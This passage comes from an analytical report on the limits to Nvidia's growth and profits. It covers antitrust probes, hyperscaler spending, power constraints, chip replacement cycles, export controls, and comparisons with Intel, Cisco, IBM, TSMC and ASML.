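Nvidia can easily outbid AMD for suppliers' capacity, but outbidding Google would take most of Nvidia's profit on the chip. These are upper limits for a bidding war that contracts and long relationships mostly prevent. They still show a limit to how far Nvidia can use its profits to secure capacity, because the more it charges for a GPU, the more a substitute such as Google's TPU is worth, and the more Google can afford to pay suppliers for the parts.

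### Competition investigations

US competition law allows high prices and large profits, but it forbids a company from keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals, for example by punishing customers who also buy elsewhere. Regulators can therefore restrict some uses of Nvidia's profits, but they have little power to limit how much it earns.

The US Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face while also conducting a years-old investigation of Nvidia's broader practices, according to Hess (2026), *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face AI* mentions pressure on customers as a further concern.

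In November, two government officials told the news site Semafor that several Justice Department investigations could affect Nvidia (Nieuws.nl, *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie*, 2026). Only the competition investigation directly targets Nvidia, according to 杨's *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (2026). The others concern Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. Semafor found no sign that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang.

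The European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing GPUs, in December 2024. That month Reuters reported that the Commission was also asking other companies whether Nvidia bundled its products. The questions were preliminary, and the Commission had not opened a formal case. French officials had raided Nvidia in 2023 in a separate national inquiry.

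China's case concerns Nvidia's takeover of the networking company Mellanox, which the Chinese market regulator approved in 2020 on conditions that included fair supply to Chinese customers and no forced bundling. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law, and said it would investigate further. Two months later the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies as part of a trade agreement. The case evidently depends on relations between the two governments as well as Nvidia's conduct.

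A fine would do little to slow the loop. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Nvidia in fiscal 2027 would be about $42 billion. Nvidia earned that much operating income in about seven weeks of the October quarter. Orders to change Nvidia's conduct could matter more, though they would affect some of the four channels much more than others.

| Channel | What regulators could restrict | What they would probably leave alone |
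|---|---|---|
| Research | Very little | Spending on new chips |
| Capacity | Contracts that stop a supplier from serving rivals | Paying for new production lines |
| Software | Purchases such as Hugging Face; deliberately poor support for rivals' chips | CUDA and its existing users |
| Customer financing | Investments or discounts on condition that customers avoid rivals | Ordinary investments and guarantees |

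Regulators' power over the leader is most direct when it tries to acquire another company, because they can act before the deal closes. Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff, as Nvidia did with Groq, may be harder to prevent than a full takeover.

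Customer financing is harder to judge. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 AI organisations. They point out that a closed loop of investments and purchases may be part of a healthy industry or a sign of anti-competitive behaviour. The difference often lies in the contract terms, and public documents leave out private deals. An investigator with the power to demand those contracts could find out whether customers promise not to buy from others in return for Nvidia's money.

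An order against exclusive contracts could come too late to change much, because by the end of a four-year investigation few customers would still be buying the chips those contracts cover. The prospect of an order may restrain Nvidia sooner, since a company under investigation has good reason to avoid exclusive terms.

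## The size of the market: how much growth is left

Even if rivals and regulators took nothing from Nvidia, its growth would eventually slow, because a company that already holds most of a market can't grow much faster than the market does. Nvidia has about 65% of the computing capacity shipped, counting custom chips. Winning the other 35% over the next four years would add only about 11% a year to its sales. For its sales to grow by 75% a year over that period, the market would also have to grow by 57% a year.

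### Four years at 75%

Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter is equivalent to $463 billion a year. The table shows what that rate would become under three growth assumptions.

| | 75% every year | 75%, then half the previous year's rate | 30% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | $0.8tn | $0.8tn | $0.6tn |
| October 2028 | $1.4tn | $1.1tn | $0.8tn |
| October 2029 | $2.5tn | $1.3tn | $1.0tn |
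| October 2030 | $4.3tn | $1.4tn | $1.3tn |

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $4.3 trillion would be 3.6% of it. By Huang's figures, Nvidia's equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, so the data centres would cost around $6 trillion a year in total. That is about a fifth of what the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. World output may be a fifth larger by 2030, which would lower these proportions only slightly.

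Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth covers only fiscal 2028. Kress reaffirmed it on 1 December and said demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). The forecast implies revenue of about $741 billion, slightly more than Amazon, the largest company by sales, took in during 2025.

Nvidia's sales would have to speed up to an average of $14.3 billion a week in fiscal 2028 to get there. They were about $8.9 billion a week in the October quarter. The company forecasts $130 billion for the current quarter, or $9.3 billion a week, since the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Nvidia does tend to forecast cautiously. It expected $108.0 billion for the October quarter and beat that by 7%.

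AMD expects the whole market for AI accelerators to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030, a third of what Nvidia alone would sell after four years at 75%. AMD's forecast also leaves Nvidia limited room to grow after fiscal 2028. Data centres bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so it should sell about $690 billion of data-centre products that year. If it kept the 77% of spending it had in the third quarter of 2025, it would sell about $1.08 trillion in 2030, which is growth of 16% a year. Even with the entire market, it would grow by only 27% a year. (The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's data-centre sales include networking equipment that AMD may not count.)

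Nvidia's estimate is higher. In November 2025 Kress forecast that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade. If every data centre used Nvidia's equipment, and that equipment made up two-thirds of the cost, Nvidia would receive $2 trillion to $2.7 trillion a year. Both companies benefit when investors believe the market is large, but even these forecasts are too small to allow four years of 75% growth.

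### What hyperscalers can pay from their own cash

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were equivalent to about 29% of that amount. The table shows the four companies' spending plans and their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, as reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

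| | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | –$33.5bn |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205bn | –$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $18.6bn |
| Meta | $135–145bn | –$2.1bn |
| Total | $720–740bn | –$26.1bn |

Some of these figures reflect unusual events. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Microsoft's figures look better than they otherwise would because outside suppliers delivered some data-centre capacity late. Amazon's shortfall is harder to attribute to such events. Its free cash flow was –$42.4 billion over the year to September, down from $14.8 billion the year before, and it plans to spend significantly more in 2027.

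Capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, according to Epoch AI figures reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, as it did at the four companies in the table.

Suppose capital spending and cash flow start equal and keep growing at those rates. Cash flow would cover 72% of spending after one year and 52% after two. If spending starts at the third quarter's rate of $840 billion a year, the companies would need about $1.2 trillion a year in outside funding after two years. US companies issued about $2 trillion of bonds in total in 2024.

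Large, profitable companies can raise a lot of money. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares in 2026, and Amazon has issued bonds. But investors are becoming more demanding. Alphabet's share price fell by more than 12% after its October results, its largest one-day fall ever, although weak advertising sales contributed. 王 reports that S&P's credit analysts expect six big spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029.

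Spending forecasts differ widely. In July, FactSet (2026) reported estimates of more than $690 billion for five hyperscalers in fiscal 2026 and more than $900 billion by fiscal 2028, or growth of about 14% a year. By October, 王 cited an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion for 2027, nearly 80% above the 2026 plans. Nvidia's forecast is plausible if the October figure is right, but under the July estimates Nvidia would need a much larger share of hyperscalers' budgets or a lot of growth from its other customers.

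The low estimates have a poor record. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But growth in spending may be pausing. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as they spent in the third.

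Five hyperscalers accounted for 30% of capital spending by all S&P 500 companies in 2025, up from 13% in 2020, and analysts expect their share to reach 52% in 2028 (S&P Global, 2026). Their share can keep rising for a while, but because Nvidia depends on them, it will increasingly depend on how much money investors will put into one kind of project.

### What AI users have to pay

Companies can borrow to buy chips, but the money must eventually come from the people and companies that use AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion from their cloud businesses in the third quarter, counting only Azure for Microsoft. That was less than Nvidia's revenue in its October quarter, and much of the cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI.

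Suppose buyers spend $1 trillion a year on AI data centres that last five years, and their investors want a 10% return. Each year's trillion must bring in about $264 billion a year for the next five years. Once five years' worth of data centres are running side by side, users have to pay about $1.3 trillion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff. If buyers spent $6 trillion a year, users would have to pay about $8 trillion. (Buildings last longer than five years, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.)

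AI revenue is far below this, but it is growing very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The labs spend much of their revenue on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold each year, and OpenAI's about threefold. For chip sellers, this is the most encouraging evidence on demand, because Anthropic's customers are paying for a large part of the increase.

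### Electricity

Customers who can afford more chips may still lack the electricity to run them. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reports that Microsoft had an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that it couldn't fulfil because it was short of power.

Nvidia earns about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt with Vera Rubin. At that rate, its customers need about 11 gigawatts of new power a year for its present data-centre sales, and would need about 17 for its fiscal 2028 sales. Four years of 75% growth from the present level would raise that to about 100 gigawatts of new power a year. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that all the world's data centres together would use only slightly more than that in 2030: 945 terawatt-hours, an average of 108 gigawatts.

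The calculation depends on how much equipment goes into each gigawatt. S&P Global cites a capital cost of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt as of September 2025, half of Huang's figure or less. At that cost, $6 trillion would pay for at least 200 gigawatts a year.

Scarce power limits the number of chips Nvidia can sell more than it limits Nvidia's revenue, because customers who can't get more power will pay more for chips that do more work per gigawatt. But revenue per gigawatt can't keep rising unless the work done with each gigawatt becomes worth that much more to customers.

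### When AI labs run out of spare capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it and could rent capacity that would otherwise have gone to others. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

If the AI labs' combined computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. From then on, the labs can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year would then require spending on AI data centres to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. It concludes that growth on this scale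 is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

Epoch AI does not expect progress in AI to stop if spending levels off. The total stock of computing power would keep growing for years, new chips would still be better than old ones, and researchers could do a lot with the computing they had. That would be enough for most users of AI. But level spending would be a serious change for Nvidia, because a chip maker earns money from selling new chips, not from the chips already in use.

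### Why chip sales can fall while use still grows

Suppose data centres have 100 chips at the start of a year and replace 20% of them each year. If they double their stock, they buy 100 chips to expand and 20 as replacements. The table shows what happens if growth then slows to 30%.

| Year | Chips at start | Bought to expand | Bought as replacements | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
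| 2 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 260 | 78 | 52 | 130 |

Sales fall by 17% in the second year, even though the number of chips in data centres grows by 30% and no customer switches supplier. This happens because sales equal the stock of chips at the start of the year times the sum of its growth rate and its replacement rate. In the second year, the stock would have to grow by 40% to keep sales at 120, and by 85% to raise sales by 75%.

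Cheaper computing makes the fall in revenue steeper. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the stock triples from 100 units to 300 and then grows by 50% to 450, sales drop from 200 units to 150, ignoring replacements. If each unit also costs 23% less, as a 30% gain in cost-effectiveness implies, revenue falls by 42%.

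Steady demand for replacement chips would cushion such a fall, so it matters how long chips last. One guide is the period over which companies spread the cost of servers in their accounts. That period is six years at Microsoft and Alphabet and five and a half at Meta. Amazon cut it from six years to five for some of its servers in 2025 because AI technology was changing faster. Companies estimate these periods themselves, and a longer one raises their current reported profits.

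Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year, but many faults don't destroy the chip, and training works chips unusually hard.

Most chips should therefore survive for five years or more, and customers will use them as long as the income from them covers the electricity. Kress said in November 2025 that A100s about six years old were still fully used. GPU rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which would be unlikely if older chips had become nearly worthless. However, both the heavy use and the higher prices result from a shortage, and an old chip is worth much less when customers can easily get a new one.

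Nvidia can't rely on replacement sales yet, because it sold so few chips five years ago. Its data-centre revenue was only $15 billion in fiscal 2023, and chips from that year will be five years old in fiscal 2028. Even if customers spent the same amount again to replace all of them, that would be about 2% of the data-centre sales expected that year, and nearly all the rest has to come from expansion.

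The chips Nvidia is selling in fiscal 2027, for about $390 billion, will reach the same age around 2031. If customers then want the same amount of computing, and chips have become 30% more cost-effective each year, replacing the old ones will cost about $105 billion. But customers short of electricity would rather fill the same buildings with the best chips their power supply can run. At today's revenue per gigawatt, Nvidia would again receive about $390 billion. Future replacement sales therefore depend heavily on whether customers are short of electricity or of uses for more computing.

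### How rarely large companies grow this fast

*The Base Rate Book* (Michael Mauboussin, Dan Callahan and Darius Majd, 2016) sorts large companies from 1950 to 2015 by inflation-adjusted sales and counts how many achieved each rate of growth. Bigger companies grew more slowly on average, and their growth rates varied less. Hardly any companies with sales above $50 billion grew by more than 45% a year for three years or longer.

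Exceptional growth can end quickly even at companies that remain very successful, as it did at Apple and Amazon. Apple's sales rose 66% in fiscal 2011, to $108 billion, then 45% the next year and 9% the year after. Amazon's rose 38% in 2020, 22% in 2021 and 9% in 2022.

Nvidia has already gone well beyond these examples. It reported that its sales grew by 65% in fiscal 2026, to $215.9 billion, and they should grow even faster in fiscal 2027, by about 96%. If it also meets its fiscal 2028 forecast, its sales will have grown by an average of 78% a year for three years, starting from about $130 billion.

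The type of company may explain some of this. In *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (2021), Mauboussin and Callahan found that companies that depend heavily on software, research and other intangible assets tend to grow faster. Nvidia owns few factories, so it can double its output as soon as its suppliers can. But results also vary more among such companies, and more of them did badly.

Nvidia's past growth is a weak reason to expect several more years of it, though it is a good reason to doubt anyone who said Nvidia couldn't grow this fast. Each further year of 75% growth would add more revenue than the year before, and the fourth would add $1.9 trillion to annualized revenue, about four times Nvidia's present sales.

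### China and export controls

China is the largest market that Nvidia leaves out of its forecasts. Its outlook for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products there, according to secwatch.observer. China provided $17 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue, in fiscal 2025. In August 2025, Huang estimated the opportunity there at about $50 billion that year, growing by perhaps 50% a year. At that rate, it would be worth about $110 billion in 2027, equal to 15% of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028.

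The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on certain less advanced chips, and the United States now considers licences for them case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company can ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and the orders can't take foundry capacity away from American buyers. China's government also discouraged companies in 2025 from buying the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell.

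Another rule, in November 2026, dealt with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) calls the rule a significant increase in scrutiny of foreign data centres in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

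These controls cost Nvidia little during a shortage, since it can sell the same chips elsewhere. Kress reaffirmed the 75% forecast two weeks after the November rule. Once supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose sales in each closed market, including China, which could have provided some of the growth it will be seeking.

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of an H100's computing power, so the year's output would equal about 480,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped that much computing power about every 18 days in the third quarter of 2025. US controls on chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory make it hard for Huawei to expand production.

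The same controls also give Huawei a large group of customers who can't buy Nvidia's best products, an advantage Nvidia's other rivals lack. Their orders pay for Huawei's research and encourage Chinese developers to write software for its chips. If Huawei overcomes its manufacturing problems, Nvidia could face an established competitor in China and in countries that buy from China.

### If AI does much of the world's work

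All these limits assume an economy much like today's. Labour earns about half of world output, or roughly $60 trillion a year, while buyers spend about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. If AI can do much of the work people are now paid for, current spending is small compared with the market AI could serve. The economy would also grow faster, so customers would have more to spend.

The $8 trillion a year that users would have to pay is 13% of the world's labour income. AI could bring in that much by doing about a quarter of all paid work at half the present cost. At a tenth of the present cost, replacing every worker would bring in only $6 trillion. Nvidia therefore needs AI to be widely useful without becoming too cheap, unless lower prices lead people to buy far more of it, as they often do. For example, companies may want a hundred times as much software testing or legal checking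 if it costs a hundredth as much.

Economists disagree about how likely this is. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains that Acemoglu classifies much of the economy's work as hard for AI because it depends on context or physical presence. Health care alone accounts for about 18% of US output. AI has since taken on much more coding and other multi-step work, the main source of the labs' recent growth, so 0.7% now looks too low. But automating nursing, building and repair work still requires capable robots as well as capable models.

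Epoch AI's GATE model is the optimistic case. In it, companies invest in computing, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. Epoch AI finds that growth speeds up dramatically over about a decade, even when unautomated tasks hold the economy back. But the model assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, which Acemoglu doubts.

A third approach uses investors' spending to estimate how much growth is left. Wachter calculates that today's AI investment makes financial sense only if productivity soon rises by a factor of about 2.7. This shows how much growth investors are counting on, but not whether they are right, since it would be circular to use their spending as evidence that it will pay off.

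Spending data so far fit either view. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its level before the boom. Revenue from AI users is better evidence, because a company that pays for AI month after month presumably finds it worth the money. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the labs' revenue as tripling each year. If that continued, revenue could reach trillions of dollars by 2030. If growth slowed to 50% a year, revenue would fall far short of what continued growth in chip sales requires.

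Timing matters as much as the eventual size of the market. Nvidia has promised to buy components through fiscal 2029, while customers may need a decade to reorganise their work around AI. Chip sales could fall sharply before they finish, then recover later.

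## What happened to earlier hardware leaders

Other hardware companies have used large profits to stay ahead of their rivals. Intel, Cisco and IBM each led an important part of the industry for many years, then stopped growing or lost ground. TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, are still ahead. The histories of these five companies are well known and their outcomes so far differ, which makes them useful for studying how profits help a company keep its lead, or fail to. Because they are famous cases rather than a random sample, they are not evidence of how often each happens.

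### Intel: three decades ahead

IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, and most PC software soon required an Intel-compatible chip. Intel's profits paid for research and its own factories, which made faster and cheaper processors than its rivals could. Its revenue grew from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to $54 billion in 2011. Around then, Intel began mass-producing a new three-dimensional transistor, about three years before TSMC did.

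The revenue figures below come from InvestCroc's *Intel Corporation* and Finboard's *INTEL CORP【INTC】*.

| | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $54.0bn | 63% | $8.4bn |
| 2015 | $55.4bn | 63% | $12.1bn |
| 2018 | $70.8bn | 62% | $13.5bn |
| 2021 | $79.0bn | 55% | $15.2bn |
| 2024 | $53.1bn | 33% | $16.5bn |

Between 2011 and 2015 Intel raised its research spending by 45%, but its gross profit rose by only 3%. Worldwide PC sales peaked at about 365 million in 2011 and fell to about 260 million by 2018. Better processors could do little to raise Intel's profit while people were buying fewer PCs.

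Phones were the growing market, and Intel had turned down the chance to make the chip for the first iPhone. Paul Otellini, then its chief executive, told The Atlantic in 2013 that the price Apple offered was below Intel's forecast of the cost. The forecast was wrong, and Apple sold about a hundred times as many phones as anyone had expected. Intel later tried to enter the mobile market by paying tablet makers to cover the extra cost of using its chips. Partly because of these payments, its mobile business lost more than $7 billion in 2013 and 2014. Tens of millions of tablets ended up with Intel chips, but few manufacturers kept buying them without the subsidy.

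Phone chips gave TSMC the volume to catch up in manufacturing. Intel had planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but did not ship chips made with it in large volumes until 2019. TSMC began producing chips on a comparable process in 2018. AMD, which had given up its factories in 2009, could now buy better manufacturing from TSMC than Intel had. AMD's share of server processors rose from under 1% in 2017 to about a quarter in 2024. In 2020, Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with processors of its own design, also made by TSMC.

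Intel's gross margin stayed around 60% for seven years after PC sales peaked, then almost halved in the next six. Its factories made the fall worse because they cost nearly as much to run half empty as full. From 2021 to 2024, Intel's revenue fell by $25.9 billion while its cost of sales rose slightly. In 2024 its manufacturing business lost $13 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive, and Intel overall lost $18.8 billion, according to heise online's *Intel lingers in the red swamp*. Nvidia avoids most of these fixed costs by using other companies' factories, but its $390 billion of supply commitments act much like fixed costs for as long as they last.

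Lack of money did not cause Intel to fall behind, since it spent about $152 billion buying back its own shares between 1990 and 2021. By 2026 it was selling shares instead, raising $23 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*).

Intel has since recovered somewhat. It shipped the first products made with its new 18A process by the end of 2025, according to its letter to shareholders. In the third quarter of 2026, its data-centre and AI revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, and its gross margin reached 43%. Blackwood attributes the growth to spending on AI infrastructure, which needs ordinary processors as well as accelerators. Intel expects the margin to drop to about 37% in the fourth quarter, so it is too early to say that the old cycle of profits reinforcing its lead has restarted.

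### Cisco: high margins without the growth

Cisco makes the routers and switches that direct traffic on computer networks. Its sales grew about 57% a year between fiscal 1995 and fiscal 2000. Rising profits lifted its share price, and it used the shares to buy dozens of smaller companies that had new technology. Many network engineers also trained on Cisco's software, which made their employers reluctant to change suppliers. In March 2000 Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, worth about $550 billion.

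A year later, Cisco's customers stopped building networks. Its revenue fell 30% in one quarter, from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory and components it had ordered for growth that didn't happen. By October 2002 its share price had fallen by almost 90%.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Gross margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $18.9bn | 64% | $2.7bn |
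| 2001 | $22.3bn | 50% | –$1.0bn |
| 2003 | $18.9bn | 70% | $3.6bn |
| 2025 | $56.7bn | 65% | $10.2bn |

Cisco's business recovered quickly, unlike those of Lucent and Nortel. It made more profit in fiscal 2003 than in fiscal 2000 on the same revenue. But its revenue grew by only about 4.5% a year from 2000 to 2025, and its share price did not pass its old peak until December 2025. Investors in 2000 had judged Cisco's lead over its rivals correctly but overestimated how fast the market would grow.

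Cisco still had around 60% of the Ethernet switch market in the mid-2010s. By 2023 its share had fallen to about 44%, according to the research firm IDC. Much of the loss came from hyperscalers, which bought from a newer company, Arista, or had simple switches made to their own designs and wrote the software themselves. Ordinary companies had less reason to leave, since few could save enough to justify retraining their staff. Nvidia's customers are divided in the same way, and hyperscalers make up a far larger part of its sales than they did of Cisco's in 2000.

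### IBM: customers who stayed

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of large computers, or mainframes, that could all run the same programs. Customers could move to a bigger machine without rewriting their software, and each program they wrote gave them another reason to stay with IBM. The company had roughly 70% of the market for much of the 1960s and 1970s. Its total revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1964 to $69 billion in 1990.

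Developers increasingly wrote new programs for smaller, cheaper computers, and mainframe lock-in could not prevent this. IBM sold PCs too, but it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and those two companies eventually earned most of the industry's profit. IBM lost about $16 billion between 1991 and 1993.

Louis Gerstner, who became IBM's chief executive in 1993, later wrote that mainframe revenue had been heading for less than $7 billion that year, down from $13 billion in 1990. IBM responded by cutting the price of a unit of mainframe processing from $63,000 to under $2,500 over seven years. Cheaper technology accounted for some of the cut, but IBM also gave up margin to keep its customers.

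IBM continued to profit from its existing mainframe customers. In 2012 an analyst at Bernstein estimated that mainframes, with their software, storage and services, still produced about a quarter of IBM's revenue and 40% of its profit. IBM's share of the mainframe market had grown because Amdahl and Hitachi, which made compatible machines, largely stopped competing in 2000. Banks and airlines still run programs on mainframes, and IBM released a new model in 2025.

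CUDA could have a similar future. If AI moved to a kind of computing that GPUs do poorly, companies might keep buying Nvidia's chips for years to run their existing programs, while most of the growth went to other companies. But CUDA is unlikely to hold customers for as long as the mainframe has, because AI software changes much faster than a bank's accounting system and AI can already do some of the work of rewriting code for other chips.

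### TSMC and ASML: leads that have lasted

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC revenue | $26.6bn | $45.5bn | $122bn |
| TSMC gross margin | 49% | 53% | 60% |
| ASML revenue | €6.3bn | €14.0bn | €32.7bn |
| ASML gross margin | 46% | 49% | 53% |

TSMC's profits, market share and technical lead have grown together, which makes it the best example of a profit loop among the five. Its share of the foundry market rose from about 48% in early 2019 to about 70% in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Two competitors, UMC and GlobalFoundries, stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018 because they could not sell enough chips to cover the cost.

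Experience is a large part of TSMC's advantage. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 to process and holds 60 large chips. Each working chip costs $600 if half of them work, but $375 if 80% do. Engineers raise that percentage by finding the causes of faults one at a time, and a foundry that processes more wafers finds them sooner. TSMC makes chips for Apple, AMD and Nvidia, and uses what it learns from each customer's chips for all of them.

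TSMC's customers also have little to gain from making their own wafers. If TSMC's gross margin is 60%, a company that pays it $10 billion a year could save at most $6 billion, even if it matched TSMC's costs from the first day. TSMC spends about that much on research each year, in addition to what it spends on plants. In the earlier example, by contrast, a customer could design an accelerator for $2 billion a year because TSMC would manufacture it.

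ASML's lead rests on extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light of a very short wavelength to print patterns on silicon. The technology took about two decades to develop, and chips made with it first went on sale in large numbers in 2019. ASML's customers helped pay for it. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research and bought 23% of its shares for €3.85 billion. Nikon and Canon, the other makers of lithography machines, abandoned EUV, so ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines.

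In 2012, Intel contributed more money than any other customer to a supplier's development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, but TSMC used EUV in production in 2019 and Intel not until 2023. Funding the supplier's progress did not give Intel an advantage over its other customers. Nvidia takes a similar risk when it pays for new packaging technology, except where its contracts reserve the output.

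TSMC and ASML also charge less than they probably could. TSMC's price is about 2.5 times its production cost and ASML's is about twice, compared with four times for Nvidia, even though ASML has no competitor in EUV. TSMC's ratio is lower partly because its costs include its expensive factories. Still, a lower margin gives customers less reason to pay for an alternative. In the earlier example, a custom chip stopped being worthwhile when Nvidia's margin fell to 60%.

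TSMC and ASML may not keep their leads forever. In 2010, Intel had a gross margin of 65% and the best factories in the world, and its advantage seemed likely to last, but Intel later lost it.

### Which of them Nvidia resembles

| Feature | Earlier leaders | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers can make a substitute | Hurt Cisco, and Intel after 2018; has barely affected TSMC and ASML | Google and Amazon already make their own chips |
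| Rivals can use equally good factories | Helped AMD catch up with Intel | AMD, Google and Broadcom all use TSMC |
| Existing programs tie customers to the product | Kept IBM's mainframes profitable | CUDA, mainly for smaller customers |
| Knowledge from production stays in the company | Helps TSMC and ASML | Partly, for the design of chips, software and racks |
| Sales depend on a building boom | Cisco in 2000 | Data centres bring in 93% of revenue |

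Nvidia resembles Intel, Cisco and IBM more than it does TSMC or ASML, but its position is in one way weaker than Intel's was. PC makers such as Dell earned thin margins and could not have designed a competing processor, so Intel had decades before a large customer replaced it. Nvidia's customers include Google, which was already using its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2015, years before the AI boom.

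Nvidia is also better placed than Intel or IBM was because it already leads the market that is growing. Intel and IBM each lost ground when customers moved to a new kind of device, and AI customers have not yet made a comparable move away from accelerators. Nvidia has also been quick to buy technology it lacked, as it did with Groq.

A person who has worked on AI infrastructure told Tully that Nvidia fears becoming a low-margin supplier like the makers of ordinary processors, because "you can only maintain a technological edge in hardware for so long". TSMC and ASML are exceptions to that rule. Intel's history only partly supports it, because its margin held up for years after its growth stopped, and collapsed only when its manufacturing fell behind.

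### How quickly high profits usually fade

Economists have measured how long high profits last in much larger groups of companies. Dennis Mueller began this work in 1977 with a study of 472 large US companies. He found that those with high profits in 1949 were on course to keep earning above-average profits indefinitely.

Later studies usually compare a company's return on assets with the average, and estimate

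next year's gap = a + k × this year's gap

where k is the persistence coefficient, and a is a constant for each company. The gap eventually settles at a / (1 − k). Suppose a company's return is 20 percentage points above average, k is 0.4 and a is 3. The gap shrinks to 11 points after one year and 7.4 after two, and then settles at 5. Most of the advantage disappears quickly, but some of it never does.

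*The Persistence of Abnormal Returns* (Puziak, 2017) lists estimates of k from 0.06 for Belgium to 0.89 in a study of 33 OECD countries, and treats about 0.4 as typical. Among the 5,303 Polish manufacturers in its own data, the correlation between companies' returns in 2006 and 2007 was 0.59, but between 2006 and 2014 it was only 0.17. *Successful in the Long Run* (Hirsch, 2018) combined 36 papers and found moderate persistence, but also signs that journals prefer to publish studies that find it, so the true figure may be lower.

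*Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) estimated both parts of the equation for manufacturers in four periods. The last two columns cover the companies that were in the most profitable third at the start of each period.

| Period | Companies | Average k | Starting profit rate | Projected long-run profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 88 | 0.22 | 39% above average | 15% above |
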